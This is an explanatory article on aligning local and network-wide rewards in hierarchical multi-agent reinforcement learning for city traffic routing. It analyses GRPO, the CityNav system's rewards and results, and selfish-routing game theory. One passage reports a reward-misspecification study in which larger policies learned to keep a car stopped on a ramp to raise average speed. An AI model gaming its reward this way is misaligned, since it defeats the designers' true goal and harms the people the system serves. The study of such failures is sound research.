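# Aligning local agents' rewards with a shared network-wide objective in hierarchical multi-agent systems

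## Two-level systems of learning agents and the rewards that train them

Multi-agent reinforcement learning is the branch of machine learning in which several agents learn by trial and error in a shared environment. In a two-level, or hierarchical, system, a coordinator sets directions for the whole network, and subordinate agents act within their own parts of it. The designer wants the whole network to do well, but training gives individual agents numerical rewards for particular results. An agent can therefore learn to increase its own reward without improving the network's performance.

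Routing cars through a city of six districts illustrates a two-level system. A car in the Harbour district has to reach the Hill district, either directly through Market or by a longer route through Riverside. The coordinator sees congestion across the city, but not on individual streets, and chooses which districts the car passes through. Once the car enters Market, the Market agent chooses the streets.

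Researchers have built two-level systems like this in simulation. *Robustness of Reinforcement Learning-Based Traffic Signal Control under Incidents* (2025) describes FMA2C, a traffic-signal controller in which a worker agent runs each intersection and a manager agent runs each region. The manager sets a desired direction of flow for its workers. The workers' reward penalises congestion and waiting, while the manager's reflects how freely traffic moves through the region. *HALO* (2025) uses one citywide policy to guide the policies of individual intersections. *An LLM-Powered Cooperative Framework for Large-Scale Multi-Vehicle Navigation* (Zhou, Han and colleagues, 2025) presents CityNav, a language-model system that routes cars with a coordinator and regional agents, much as in the imagined city.

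The main reason to divide the work is to reduce the number of options each agent must choose from. If each of six districts offers ten candidate routes, a central agent must choose among a million combinations at every step, whereas six district agents each choose among ten routes. The drawback is that the six separate choices have to fit together.

### How an agent learns from reward

An agent receives observations and chooses actions using its policy, a rule that usually gives each possible action a probability based on the observation. The Market agent might observe the queues on its own streets and the district the car must enter next. Its action is a route, and its reward might be minus the number of minutes the car then spends in Market. The return is the sum of these rewards over a whole run, such as one simulated morning. Murphy (2024), in *Reinforcement Learning*, defines the agent's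 goal as finding the policy with the highest expected sum of rewards.

Other agents complicate this in two ways. First, the environment responds to the joint action, meaning all the agents' choices together, although each agent typically observes only part of the environment. Second, the other agents are also learning, so the best behavior for each agent can change during training. A route that worked well for the Market agent early in training may stop working once the Riverside agent changes its behavior.

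Policy-gradient methods adjust the policy directly. The agent tries actions, and training then makes the ones that turned out well more probable. "Well" needs a standard of comparison, and the usual one is the advantage. Write Q(s, a) for the return the agent can expect after taking action a in situation s, and V(s) for the return it can expect there on average under its present policy. The advantage is the difference:

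A(s, a) = Q(s, a) − V(s)

If cars normally need 12 minutes to cross Market and a certain route takes 10, that route has an advantage of +2. The update moves the policy's parameters in the direction

A(s, a) × ∇ log π(a | s)

where π(a | s) is the probability the policy gives to the action and ∇ log π(a | s) is the change in the parameters that would raise that probability fastest. A positive advantage makes the action more likely next time, a negative one less likely.

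Subtracting V(s) leaves the expected update unchanged, as Murphy shows. The probabilities of all actions in a situation must add up to one, so the effects of giving every action the same bonus cancel out on average. The subtraction does reduce variance, the amount by which the update varies from one sample to the next.

### Scoring each answer against its group

The hard part is estimating V(s). Older methods train a second network, the critic, to predict it, and for language models the critic is typically about as large as the model itself. *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which takes less computation because it needs no critic. The model produces several answers to the same question, a scorer marks each one, and the group's average mark replaces the critic's prediction. The original version then divides each answer's difference from the average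 by the group's standard deviation, which measures how widely the marks spread. Every token, or word fragment, in an answer gets the advantage of the whole answer. With 64 sampled answers per question, this training raised the model's accuracy on MATH, a set of competition problems, from 46.8% to 51.7%.

Suppose a car bound for Hill is at the western edge of the district, and the Market agent samples four answers for this situation. A simulator scores them 2, 4, 4 and 10, so the mean is 5. The squared differences from the mean are 9, 1, 1 and 25, which average 9, so the standard deviation is 3.

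| Answer | Score | Score minus mean | Divided by standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2 | −3 | −1.00 |
| B | 4 | −1 | −0.33 |
| C | 4 | −1 | −0.33 |
| D | 10 | +5 | +1.67 |

Training makes D more likely and the other three less likely, even though all four scores are positive. If all four answers had scored 5, every advantage would be zero and the agent would learn nothing.

The division in the last column is optional. Suppose that in a second situation the route hardly matters and the scores are 4.7, 4.9, 4.9 and 5.5. The differences from the mean and the standard deviation are both a tenth as large as before, so the advantages after division are exactly those in the table. A choice that barely matters then affects the policy as much as one that matters a great deal. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical guide to this kind of training, calls this a difficulty bias, because the division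 inflates differences most on questions that the model nearly always gets right or nearly always gets wrong. CityNav and a variant named Dr. GRPO both use the undivided difference. Whether to divide may not matter much in practice. *Prompt Dominance and Asymmetric Verifier Costs* (2026) compared four variants of the calculation on a model with one billion parameters and found average accuracies between 49.7% and 53.7% on school mathematics problems after 80 training steps. That was a short run on a small model, with only two repetitions of each variant.

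The "group" in GRPO is a set of alternative answers from one agent to one situation, not a team of agents, and the answers are not supposed to affect each other. Gao, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *When Rewards Depend on the Group, GRPO Plays a Tournament*, describe group-relative methods as the default way to train language models by reinforcement learning. They prove that when the answers do affect each other's rewards, GRPO with four answers credits each one with its own reward minus a third of what it adds to the other three's rewards. An answer can therefore gain credit by lowering the rewards of the others. When they trained a model to reproduce the spread of human opinion on survey questions, using two answers per question, GRPO raised the squared error from 0.20 to 0.49.

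In the traffic example, a trainer should therefore test the four routes in four separate copies of the simulation. If all four were tested in the same simulated morning, traffic on one route could slow traffic on the others. Scoring that morning as a whole would not help either, because all four answers would receive the same score and their advantages would be zero.

### Individual rewards, shared rewards and the global objective

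An individual reward is a training score computed from one agent's own task or results, such as the negative of the delay inside Market. A shared reward is a single score that every agent receives, meant to reflect the result of the whole system. The global objective is the quantity the designer wants the system to maximise, whether or not any agent receives it as a reward. A problem is called fully cooperative when all rewards are identical, zero-sum when they are exactly opposed, and mixed-motive when they fall anywhere in between.

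The global objective can be the sum of the individual rewards and still differ from what each agent pursues. In *Assigning Credit with Partial Reward Decoupling in Multi-Agent Proximal Policy Optimization* (2024), agents receive individual rewards, but the designer seeks the policies with the highest total reward. Achieving that total may require an agent to give up some of its own reward, and training it only on that reward gives it no incentive to do so.

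A shared reward aligns local agents with the network-wide objective only as far as it measures that objective. *Demonstration-guided Deep Reinforcement Learning for Coordinated Ramp Metering and Perimeter Control* (2023), a study of traffic control on large networks, rewards all agents with the number of trips completed in the current interval. The aim is low total travel time, and the paper concedes that maximizing trips completed in the current interval may not achieve it. Average travel time can also mislead if it counts only finished trips. If 20 of 100 cars arrive after 10 minutes and the other 80 sit in gridlock, the average is 10 minutes, which looks better than the 25-minute average when all 100 cars arrive after 25 minutes. Zhou and colleagues report this effect among the methods they compared with CityNav.

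Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022), in *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, tested such errors deliberately. In one simulation, cars from an on-ramp merge onto a highway, and a learned policy controls some of them. The true aim is a short average commute with smooth driving, but training rewards the average speed of all cars. Small policy networks learned to merge, while larger ones learned to keep the car stopped on the ramp because this can raise the average speed. For example, suppose merging would slow all twenty cars to 25 metres per second. If the merging car instead stands still and the other nineteen drive at 30, the average rises to 28.5, but the stopped car never finishes its commute. *Correlated Proxies* (2024), which uses the same ramp as a test case, adds that the stopped car blocks everyone queuing behind it.

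Pan and colleagues sort such mistakes into three types. A reward can give the right considerations the wrong weights, use a different quantity to stand for the same idea (such as speed for commuting time), or cover too little space or time. For example, a city that monitors only its highways may push congestion onto local streets. This last type is relevant to two-level systems because a "network-wide" score often covers less than the network. CityNav's shared reward, for instance, averages travel times over only the regions on a car's planned route. In the experiments by Pan and colleagues, three of the four faulty traffic rewards led to worse results on the true objective.

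### Four problems that look alike from outside

Two-level systems that perform badly usually show the same symptom, a congested city, and descriptions of the problem are often loose. HALO, for example, warns that separate agents at each intersection risk "local myopia", meaning policies that lack coordination and limit the performance of the whole network. This could mean that the agents have conflicting goals, or that they share a goal but their choices do not fit together. It helps to distinguish four problems because their remedies differ.

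Goals conflict when an agent can raise its own reward by lowering the global objective. The Market agent sends through traffic out into Riverside, which cuts delay by 5 minutes in Market but adds 8 minutes in Riverside. The agent has learned its task well, but its reward leaves out the delay in Riverside. Giving every agent the same reward formula does not remove the conflict, because "minimise delay in your own district" gives six agents six different goals. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025) likewise treats agents as sharing an objective only if they have identical preferences over outcomes. Two agents who both want a prize that only one can win do not share an objective.

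Coordination can fail even when agents share a goal. Harbour and Market both want the lowest delay in the city, and either of two bridges between them would work, but Harbour sends its cars to the north bridge while Market has cleared the streets behind the south one. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* reports an experiment with two language models, one trained on American rules for giving way to emergency vehicles (pull right) and one on Indian rules (pull left). Together they failed to clear a path in 31 of 40 simulations, compared with 2 of 40 for models without this training. Either convention works if everyone follows it. According to the report, such failures should become rarer as agents get better at communicating, whereas conflicts of interest may get worse as agents grow more capable.

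Credit assignment means working out how much each agent's actions contributed to a joint result. If delay falls across the city on a morning when all six districts tried something new, nobody can tell which change helped. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* lists this problem under coordination failures, which is reasonable because it makes coordination harder to learn. But the fault lies in the evidence a learner receives, and it can persist even when goals agree and a good joint plan is available. In a small example, the Market agent tries four answers on four simulated mornings, and only the last one helps the city, by 2 points. The other districts are also experimenting, and their choices add 5, 1, 3 and −2 points. The shared scores are therefore 5, 1, 3 and 0, with a mean of 2.25, so the one helpful answer gets an advantage of −2.25 and training makes it less likely. Over many mornings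 the disturbance from the other districts should average out, but learning is slow and erratic in the meantime. In the terms of *Assigning Credit with Partial Reward Decoupling in Multi-Agent Proximal Policy Optimization*, poor credit assignment appears as high variance in the policy gradient.

The remaining problem is a wrongly specified global objective, where the designer's formula for the whole network fails to capture what people want from it. All six agents cooperate to raise the average speed of traffic, but they do it by keeping cars waiting on the ramps. Commuters are worse off even though the agents' goals agree, their actions fit together and each agent's credit for the result may be perfectly clear.

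These definitions suggest that a shared reward will affect the four differently. If every agent received only one common score, their rewards could not conflict, but Harbour and Market would still have to settle on a bridge. Credit would probably become harder to assign, because each agent's score would include the effects of everyone else's choices. Any error in the common score would also influence all six agents at once. The effects of training in two stages are less clear, since agents enter the shared stage with habits learned from individual rewards and may still receive some individual reward. It is therefore as much an empirical question as a theoretical one whether training on individual rewards and then on a shared reward reduces the conflict between local and global goals, and how it affects coordination, credit assignment and the harm that a badly chosen objective can cause.

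## CityNav: city routing with a coordinator, regional agents and two rewards

CityNav applies the two-level design to a simulated New York City road network with 429,581 intersections and about 1.6 million road segments. Zhou, Lai, Han and Liu presented it in October 2025. Its agents read a written description of current traffic and pick a route from a list.

The agents route only a random 2% of the trips, which come from taxi records. The other 98%, along with further background traffic, follow patterns that the researchers calibrated to official travel surveys. The experiments run in SUMO, an open-source simulator that models each vehicle individually.

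### How a car gets its route

CityNav first divides the road network into regions with the Louvain method, a standard algorithm for finding clusters in a graph. The algorithm starts with each intersection in its own cluster. It moves an intersection into a neighbouring cluster whenever that raises the modularity, which is the share of links that fall inside clusters minus the share expected from random links. It then treats each cluster as a single point and repeats the process. The resulting regions have many roads inside them and relatively few between them. This suits a two-level system because most effects of a regional agent's choices should stay within its region. Traffic can still spill into other regions. One region in a sample prompt, for example, has 72 boundary crossings.

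The coordinator chooses the sequence of regions for each car. In Zhou and colleagues' example, a car has to get from region 12 to region 4. The prompt gives the vehicle count, average speed, congestion score and share of capacity in use for ten regions. It lists four possible sequences, one passing only through region 3 and three longer ones through regions 6 and 2. The stated goals are to minimise travel time across the whole system, balance the load between regions and avoid severe congestion.

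A regional agent then chooses from a short list of candidate paths through its region. The sample prompt for the same car lists three, although its reply format allows five. These paths show how local and global goals can conflict. The quickest takes 56 seconds but uses a road that the coordinator advises avoiding. Another takes 109 seconds and leads to a less congested crossing into the next region. The slowest takes 217 seconds and ends at the crossing that the largest number of other cars plan to use. The prompt includes a reminder not to rely on travel time alone.

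The regional agents therefore receive network-wide instructions in plain words, whatever their rewards are. Some cooperation could come from the base model following the prompt, before any reinforcement learning.

### The individual reward and the shared reward

CityNav's equations combine the two rewards in a weighted sum:

r = α · r_ind + (1 − α) · r_share

Here r_ind is the individual reward, r_share is the shared reward and α, the mixing weight, is the fraction of the reward that is individual. In their introduction, Zhou and colleagues instead describe agents learning first from individual rewards and then from a shared one. An agent trained that way would form a policy before the shared reward had any influence. The equations contain no second stage, and both rewards affect every update through the weighted sum.

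The researchers also don't report the mixing weight, so CityNav's agents could have trained almost entirely on either their own results or the common score. The training settings list "α = 16", but that is an unrelated scaling factor in the fine-tuning method.

The individual reward starts from the ratio

τ / (τ + τ̂)

where τ is the car's actual travel time and τ̂ is the time it would need on empty roads. CityNav then subtracts a penalty for idling. As printed, the ratio points the wrong way. With a free-flow time of 300 seconds, a car that takes 300 seconds scores 300/600 = 0.5, and a car that takes 900 seconds scores 900/1,200 = 0.75. The idling penalty would have to cost the slow car an extra 0.25 just to bring the two level. A car that loses its time on a long detour, moving steadily, might idle very little and keep most of its advantage.

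Putting τ̂ in the numerator would fix the problem, because the two cars would then score 0.5 and 0.25. The printed version is probably a misprint, since training more than halved average travel time in New York, which would be surprising if slower trips had earned more reward. Anyone reusing the formula should check which term is the numerator, and the value of α, against the project's public code.

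The shared reward has a different weakness in that it covers only the regions on the car's chosen route. For a car going from Harbour through Market to Hill, it omits Riverside. If the Market agent pushes traffic into Riverside, both rewards could improve while traffic across the city as a whole gets slower.

Averaging can also favour a longer route if each region counts equally. The congestion scores in the sample prompt illustrate this, although the reward itself uses travel times. The direct sequence, 12–3–4, has scores of 2.3, 1.5 and 3.2, with a mean of 2.33. The sequence 12–6–2–18–4 has scores of 2.3, 2.1, 2.8, 1.2 and 3.2, with a mean of 2.32. The second route crosses two more regions, one of them on the prompt's list of overloaded regions, but its average is slightly better because region 18 has a low score.

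### How the two levels train together

Both levels use Qwen-3-8B, an open language model with eight billion parameters. Zhou and colleagues fine-tune it with LoRA, which keeps the original weights fixed and learns a small correction to them. Each correction is the product of two thin matrices, here of rank 8, so adapting a 4,096 by 4,096 weight matrix means training about 65,500 numbers instead of 16.8 million.

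The training objective adds together one GRPO term for each level:

maximise E [ Σ over ℓ ∈ {global, local} of ( (1/N) Σᵢ L_clip,i(θ_ℓ) − β · KL(π_θℓ ‖ π_ref,ℓ) ) ]

L_clip rewards the model for making high-advantage answers more likely, and limits how much a single update can gain by changing an answer's probability. KL measures how far the trained model's answer probabilities have moved from those of a reference model, and β sets the size of the penalty for moving away. The parameters θ_global belong to the coordinator, and θ_local to the regional agents, which apparently all share one set.

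The sum does not itself connect the two levels, although Zhou and colleagues describe this as joint training. The regional term does not contain θ_global, and the coordinator's term does not contain the regional model's parameters, so training the two models separately on the same data would give the same updates. The levels can influence each other only through the traffic they produce together and through the rewards. This makes it important that the shared reward give the agents usable information.

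In some circumstances it would give them none. GRPO compares each answer with the average of its group, so the advantage of answer i splits into two parts:

Aᵢ = α (r_ind,i − mean r_ind) + (1 − α) (r_share,i − mean r_share)

If every answer in the group receives the same shared reward, the second part is zero. Suppose α is 0.5 and three answers have individual rewards of 0.4, 0.5 and 0.6. If the shared reward is 0.2, the totals are 0.30, 0.35 and 0.40, and the advantages are −0.05, 0 and +0.05. If the shared reward is 0.9, the totals rise to 0.65, 0.70 and 0.75, but the advantages stay the same. The agents would learn from their individual rewards alone, and α would only change the size of the updates. CityNav's optimiser, AdamW, would reduce even that effect because it rescales its steps. α would then mainly affect the strength of the rewards relative to the KL penalty.

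The cancellation would occur if the trainer gave the whole group one network score. Using separate copies of the simulation would avoid it. The coordinator is partly protected either way, because its answers name different regions and so lead to different averages. A regional agent is less protected, because all its candidate paths belong to the same sequence of regions. With a single network score, the shared reward would cancel out for the regional agents, which it is supposed to align with the rest of the network.

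Even with separate simulations, a single car's route would have only a weak effect on the shared reward. Regions 12, 3 and 4 in the sample prompt hold a total of 46 vehicles. Suppose a path saves its own car 100 seconds but delays the other drivers by a total of 300 seconds. Average travel time rises by 200/46, or about 4 seconds, while the car's own time falls by 100 seconds. Unless α is small, the individual reward will outweigh the shared one.

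Another doubt concerns the sampling temperature, which controls how varied a model's answers are. Zhou and colleagues set it to 0.1, which greatly exaggerates the model's existing preferences. A 60–40 preference between two paths becomes roughly 98–2. If they also used this setting during training, about 93% of groups of four in this example would contain the same path four times, leaving nothing to compare. They may have used it only to test the finished system, which would be more usual.

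### Results in New York and Chicago

Zhou and colleagues compared CityNav with six path-search methods and three reinforcement-learning systems. Dijkstra's algorithm finds the shortest path by road length. S-DTA repeatedly simulates traffic to find a better assignment of cars to routes, and DyAM marks areas to avoid and directs cars around them. The table gives their results for the full New York network, where none of the competing reinforcement-learning systems converged in training.

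| Method | Trips completed | Average travel time (s) | Average delay (s) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dijkstra | 645 | 704 | 36,786 |
| S-DTA | 758 | 645 | 35,670 |
| DyAM | 778 | 10,760 | 20,332 |
| CityNav | 2,952 | 2,771 | 4,207 |

CityNav completed 3.8 times as many trips as DyAM, the best competitor (Zhou and colleagues write "more than four times"). Average travel time leaves out the cars stuck in gridlock, so by that measure alone S-DTA would appear more than four times as fast as CityNav.

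Average delay, which measures how much longer a trip takes than it would on empty roads, is more informative here. Delay cannot exceed travel time for the same set of cars, but average delay is higher than average travel time for all four methods in the table, presumably because the delay figures include cars still stuck in traffic. CityNav's average delay is about a fifth of DyAM's, consistent with its lead in completed trips.

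CityNav also outperformed Dijkstra in Manhattan, though its lead in completed trips was smaller, at 393 to 378. Its average travel time was 668 seconds, compared with 1,315 for Dijkstra. Because CityNav completed more trips, its shorter average is hard to explain as an effect of counting only the easy ones.

On the Upper East Side, a network of 3,955 intersections, CityNav ranked sixth of ten methods, with an average travel time of 257.5 seconds. Every method completed all 40 controlled trips, so the averages are directly comparable. AlphaRoute, a multi-agent system that plans routes with tree search, averaged 199.8 seconds, 22% less than CityNav. The other two reinforcement-learning systems and two of the path-search methods also beat CityNav. CityNav's advantage seems to come from handling large networks, since older methods find better routes on a neighbourhood-sized problem.

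The researchers tested whether CityNav transfers to an unfamiliar city by running the New York model in Chicago without further training. It completed 1,073 trips. Zhou and colleagues describe this throughput as about twice that of the best path-search method, but by their own figures DyAM completed 788 trips, so the lead is 36%. They also credit CityNav with considerably lower travel times, but its average was 1,609 seconds, while four of the six competitors averaged between 420 and 482 seconds, though over fewer completed trips. CityNav's average delay of 2,562 seconds is better evidence that the model transfers, since the lowest average among the competitors was 12,797 seconds.

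The Chicago comparison includes no other learned system. *URB*, a public benchmark for routing connected autonomous vehicles, provides 29 real-world networks and ready-made multi-agent learning algorithms for this kind of comparison, but CityNav has no published result on it.

A further test increased the controlled trips in New York from 2% to 10% of total demand during the morning peak. Completed trips rose about fourfold, from 1,022 to 4,294, and average travel time doubled from 1,413 to 2,923 seconds. Zhou and colleagues attribute the slowdown to heavier traffic. That is reasonable if the extra controlled cars were added to the existing traffic, and their description of the test as a denser traffic environment suggests they were. If the controlled cars replaced uncontrolled ones, the result would be worrying, because routing more of the traffic with CityNav would have made journeys slower.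 The researchers report no competitor's results at the higher levels.

They also replaced CityNav's trained model with Qwen3-Max, DeepSeek-R1 and o4-mini, three much larger general-purpose models. The small trained model achieved the lowest average travel time in both cities and used 58% as many tokens as Qwen3-Max. This suggests that specialised training can make up for a model's smaller size on this task. However, the comparison relies on average travel time, and would be more convincing if it also included the number of completed trips.

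### Removing the training or the hierarchy

Zhou and colleagues ran two ablations on the New York network, simulating midnight to noon, to measure how much individual components contribute to CityNav's performance. Without reinforcement learning, CityNav completed 1,883 trips instead of 2,952, and average delay rose from 4,207 to 9,324 seconds. When a single central agent replaced the hierarchy, only 493 trips finished, fewer than with Dijkstra's algorithm.

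Without reward training, CityNav already completed 1,105 more trips than DyAM, its best competitor, and training added another 1,069. About half of CityNav's lead therefore comes from the hierarchy, the prompts and the base model.

The drop to 493 trips supports dividing the work, since the single agent had to follow the whole city and also route individual cars. Zhou and colleagues do not say whether they trained this agent in the same way as the full system. If they did not, the drop reflects the loss of that training as well as the loss of the hierarchy.

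Average waiting time was worse with reinforcement learning (89.34 seconds) than without it (53.25), although the other measures improved and the individual reward penalises idling. Training may have taught the agents to accept more stops in exchange for shorter trips, but the waiting figures are hard to trust. In the Dijkstra run, cars had an average delay of more than ten hours but an average waiting time of only 99 seconds. Cars in a jam may creep forward instead of standing still, but that is unlikely to explain so large a gap. The apparent rise in waiting is therefore weak evidence against the training, and CityNav's narrow lead over the next-best method on this measure (89 seconds against 91) is equally weak evidence in its favour.

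The more serious gap for aligning local and global goals is that no run used only the individual reward or only the shared reward. Turning off reinforcement learning removes both, along with everything the model learned from practice about reading the prompts and choosing sensible paths. A purely individual reward might have produced the same 2,952 trips. Testing this would require training the same hierarchy for the same number of steps with α set to 1 (individual reward only), 0 (shared reward only) and a few values in between. If the α = 1 version did as well as the others, the shared reward would have contributed nothing.

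A later system comes somewhat closer to such a test. *TrafficClaw* (Lai, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), whose six authors include all four of CityNav's, trains a single language-model agent to control traffic signals, highway speed limits, buses and taxis. The agent writes code that sets these controls, so it does not have to choose a path for every car. GRPO trains it on a network-wide reward that combines throughput, average travel time and improvement over a conventional method. Longer travel times lower the reward, and including throughput makes it harder for a gridlocked network to score well. A second language model judges whether the agent's actions fit together, and its score serves as an additional coordination reward.

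Lai and colleagues then removed the coordination reward and measured the average travel time of all vehicles in Manhattan, in seconds:

| Controls | Optimised separately | Optimised together, without coordination reward | Optimised together, with coordination reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Buses and signals | 465.95 | 461.06 | 459.87 |
| Highway speed limits and signals | 459.71 | 463.40 | 451.85 |
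| Highway speed limits and ramp signals | 505.04 | 506.06 | 504.62 |

The coordination reward improved results in all three cases, by 2.5% for highways with signals but only about 0.3% for the other two. The table gives no measure of variation between runs, so the smaller differences could be due to chance. Without the coordination reward, joint control did slightly worse than separate control in two of the three cases, even though the agent was still learning from the network-wide reward. This hints that scoring the whole network does not automatically produce coordinated decisions.

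The TrafficClaw experiment does not settle the question about CityNav. It removed a language model's judgement of the agent's plan but kept the reward for measured network performance throughout. TrafficClaw also has one agent controlling everything, so it has no separate agents whose rewards could conflict with a shared one.

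## How agents that each do well can make the whole do worse

CityNav's published experiments do not show what would happen if each regional agent learned only from its own results. Game theorists have studied a simpler version of the question and shown that the whole network can slow down even when every driver picks the quickest route for themselves.

The harm comes from a cost that each driver's own reward leaves out. Suppose x cars share a road and each takes t(x) minutes, so that together they spend x · t(x) minutes on it. One more car raises that total by roughly

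t(x) + x · t′(x)

where t′(x) is the delay that an extra car causes each car already there. The new driver experiences only the t(x). The remainder falls on the other drivers, and economists call it an externality.

Local optimisation does no harm when agents' choices don't affect each other's costs, as when an extra car slows nobody down or the agents' tasks are independent. Agents that each minimise their own cost then also minimise the total. Local optimisation is also harmless when the best choice for one agent happens to be best for the others. If each agent's reward already includes the costs it imposes on others, no agent gains by harming the whole, although agents can still fail to coordinate.

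### Two roads and ten cars

In an example that goes back to the economist Arthur Pigou, ten cars choose between two roads. One road always takes an hour. The other takes x/10 hours when x cars use it, so a single car takes 6 minutes and all ten take an hour each.

| Cars on the variable road | Time on that road (minutes) | Total car-hours | Minutes a driver saves by leaving the one-hour road |
|---|---|---|---|
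| 5 | 30 | 7.5 | 24 |
| 6 | 36 | 7.6 | 18 |
| 8 | 48 | 8.4 | 6 |
| 9 | 54 | 9.1 | 0 |
| 10 | 60 | 10.0 | – |

The best split is five cars on each road, but it is not stable. A driver who leaves the one-hour road saves 24 minutes and delays each of the five cars on the other road by 6 minutes. Total travel time rises by 6 minutes, but the driver who switched has no reason to care about the others' delay. Drivers keep switching until nine cars are on the variable road. The tenth driver would take an hour on either road, so nine and ten cars are both equilibria, with total travel times of 9.1 and 10 car-hours.

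With all ten cars on the variable road, nobody is better off than under the even split. Five drivers still take an hour, and the other five now take an hour instead of 30 minutes.

CityNav's individual reward depends on a car's own travel time, so agents trained on that reward alone would have the same incentives as these drivers. A reward that penalized each car for the delay it causes would remove the incentive to switch.

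### A free road that makes every trip longer

Pigou's example uses a fixed road network. In 1968, the mathematician Dietrich Braess showed that adding a road can make every driver's trip take longer.

Suppose 4,000 drivers travel from Start to End, through either A or B. The road from Start to A takes x/100 minutes with x cars on it, and the road from A to End always takes 45 minutes. On the route through B, the first road always takes 45 minutes and the second takes x/100. The drivers split evenly, so each trip takes 2,000/100 + 45 = 65 minutes.

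Now the city opens a link from A to B that takes no time to cross. The first driver to use it combines the two variable roads and arrives in about 40 minutes, a saving of 25. All the other drivers follow, because a variable road takes 40 minutes even with all 4,000 cars on it, and the alternative takes 45. Every trip then takes 40 + 40 = 80 minutes. A driver who went back to an old route would take 85 minutes.

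If a coordinator sent 500 drivers over the link and split the rest evenly, the average trip would take 64.7 minutes, slightly less than without the link. But the 500 would arrive in 45 minutes and the other 3,500 in 67.5, so all 3,500 would want to switch. Likewise, in a two-level system, giving subordinate agents more routes can make the network perform worse if each agent is rewarded only for its own trips.

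The same thing can happen with language models. *The Effect of State Representation on LLM Agent Behavior* (Goodyear, Guo and Johari, 2025) describes an experiment in which 18 copies of GPT-4o played a small version of this game for 40 rounds. At equilibrium, each trip costs 300 without the link and 360 with it. The experiment varied how the prompt described past rounds. When the prompt gave each agent a short summary of its own choices and how much it could have saved by choosing differently, an average of 17.7 of the 18 agents took the link. Human players in an earlier experiment averaged 14.8. When the prompt instead contained the full conversation, with everyone's choices and the agent's raw payoffs, an average of only 4.7 agents took it. Summaries generally brought the agents closer to the game-theoretic prediction and left them with lower payoffs.

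It is less certain how common the paradox is on real roads. *Inequality in Congestion Games with Learning Agents* (2026) cites observations in New York, Boston and Seoul, but Youn, Jeong and Gastner (2007), in *The Price of Anarchy in Transportation Networks*, described the empirical evidence at the time as sketchy. They simulated trips between two points in Boston across the city's 246 main road links, and found that closing any one of six links would have shortened the trips. They found seven such links in London and twelve in New York.

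### The price of anarchy

The price of anarchy is the total cost at the worst equilibrium divided by the lowest possible total cost. For Pigou's ten cars it is 10/7.5, or 4/3. For Braess's drivers it is 80/64.7, or about 1.24.

Tim Roughgarden and Éva Tardos proved in 2002 that the ratio never exceeds 4/3 if delays are linear, as *The Price of Anarchy in Routing Games* (2019) recounts. The result holds for a network of any shape. *Improving the Price of Anarchy for Selfish Routing via Coordination Mechanisms* (2012) specifies that the delay on each road must have the form a·x + b, with neither a nor b negative. Each driver must also be too small a part of the traffic to affect the delays alone.

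A short proof, simpler than the original, shows where the number comes from. Let f be the traffic on a road at equilibrium and g its traffic in the best arrangement, and let t(f) and t(g) be the corresponding delays on that road.

1. Freeze every road's delay at its equilibrium value. Each driver is already on the quickest path, so moving drivers around cannot reduce the total at these frozen delays. Summed over all roads, f · t(f) is therefore at most g · t(f).
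2. Because delays are linear, g · t(f) equals g · t(g) + a · g · (f − g). Summed over all roads, the first part is the optimal cost.
3. The product g · (f − g) is largest when g is half of f, where it equals f²/4. The second part is therefore at most a · f²/4, which is at most a quarter of f · t(f).
4. So the equilibrium cost is at most the optimal cost plus a quarter of the equilibrium cost. Rearranging gives the bound of 4/3.

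Pigou's example reaches the bound because the best arrangement puts exactly half the equilibrium traffic on the variable road, and that road has no fixed delay. *Lecture 15—Price of Anarchy* (Sakos, 2025) also proves the general result by reducing it to networks like Pigou's, so no network with linear delays, however complicated, can do worse than two parallel roads.

If either condition fails, the losses can be larger. With a limited number of drivers, each of whom noticeably affects the delays, the worst case is 5/2. Correa, de Jong and colleagues proved that when all n drivers share the same start and destination, the exact worst case is (5n − 2)/(2n + 1), or about 2.3 for ten drivers. The lower worst case of 4/3 therefore does not apply to systems with a few large agents.

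Steeper delays also raise the limit. By the formulas in *Transportation Network Analysis, Volume I* (2025), it is about 1.63 if delays grow with the square of traffic and 1.90 if they grow with the cube. For the fourth power, which traffic engineers often use, it is 2.15. The limit rises because selfish drivers forgo a much larger time saving than in the linear case. In Pigou's two-road example, if the variable road takes (x/10)⁴ hours, moving a third of the traffic to the other road cuts the time on the variable road from an hour to about 12 minutes.

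### Losses on real road networks

Nobody can observe a city's best possible traffic pattern, so every measurement of the price of anarchy relies on a model or a substitute for the optimum. Youn and colleagues took the main roads of Boston, London and New York from Google Maps and calculated the equilibrium and the optimum for traffic between one pair of points in each city. In their model, delays grew with the tenth power of traffic. The price of anarchy peaked at 1.24 in London, 1.28 in New York and 1.30 in Boston, where the peak occurred with 10,000 vehicles an hour travelling from Harvard Square to Boston Common. The theoretical worst case for delays this steep is about 3.5. The peaks probably overstate the typical loss, since they occur at the least favourable traffic volumes and the model leaves out all other trips.

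Çolak, Lima and González (2016), in *Understanding congested travel in urban areas*, modelled whole metropolitan regions. They used at least three weeks of mobile phone records from each region to estimate who drives where in the morning peak, and calculated average travel times in minutes under different routing schemes.

| City | Empty roads | Selfish equilibrium | Social optimum | Equilibrium divided by optimum |
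|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rio de Janeiro | 20.6 | 34.7 | 32.1 | 1.08 |
| San Francisco Bay Area | 21.1 | 33.6 | 31.0 | 1.08 |
| Boston | 19.3 | 27.5 | 26.2 | 1.05 |
| Lisbon | 22.4 | 30.4 | 28.3 | 1.07 |
| Porto | 15.3 | 19.3 | 18.2 | 1.06 |

Selfish routing accounts for 16% to 28% of the time lost to congestion, or between 1.1 and 2.6 minutes a trip. The rest would remain even under perfect coordination, because too many people want to drive at once. The model gave longer travel times than an online map service. Çolak and colleagues take this as a sign that real drivers' routes fall somewhere between the equilibrium and the optimum, though errors in the estimated demand could also explain it.

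These savings are far smaller than CityNav's lead over its competitors. Much of that lead probably comes from finding uncongested routes, which helps the car as well as everyone else, rather than from getting cars to sacrifice for each other. But the comparison is loose, because Çolak and colleagues used a static model, which cannot show a queue growing until it blocks the junctions behind it, and most of the damage in CityNav's simulations came from gridlock.

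*Routing Games in the Wild* (Monnot, Benita and Piliouras, 2017) used recorded trips in Singapore instead of a traffic model. It analysed the morning trips of 15,875 students who carried sensors that recorded their location every 13 seconds, and divided their travel times by Google's times for the same trips in free-flowing traffic. No routing plan can make trips faster than they would be on empty roads, so this ratio is an upper limit on the price of anarchy for the observed traffic. The ratio was 1.34 overall, 1.18 for public transport and 1.86 for cars.

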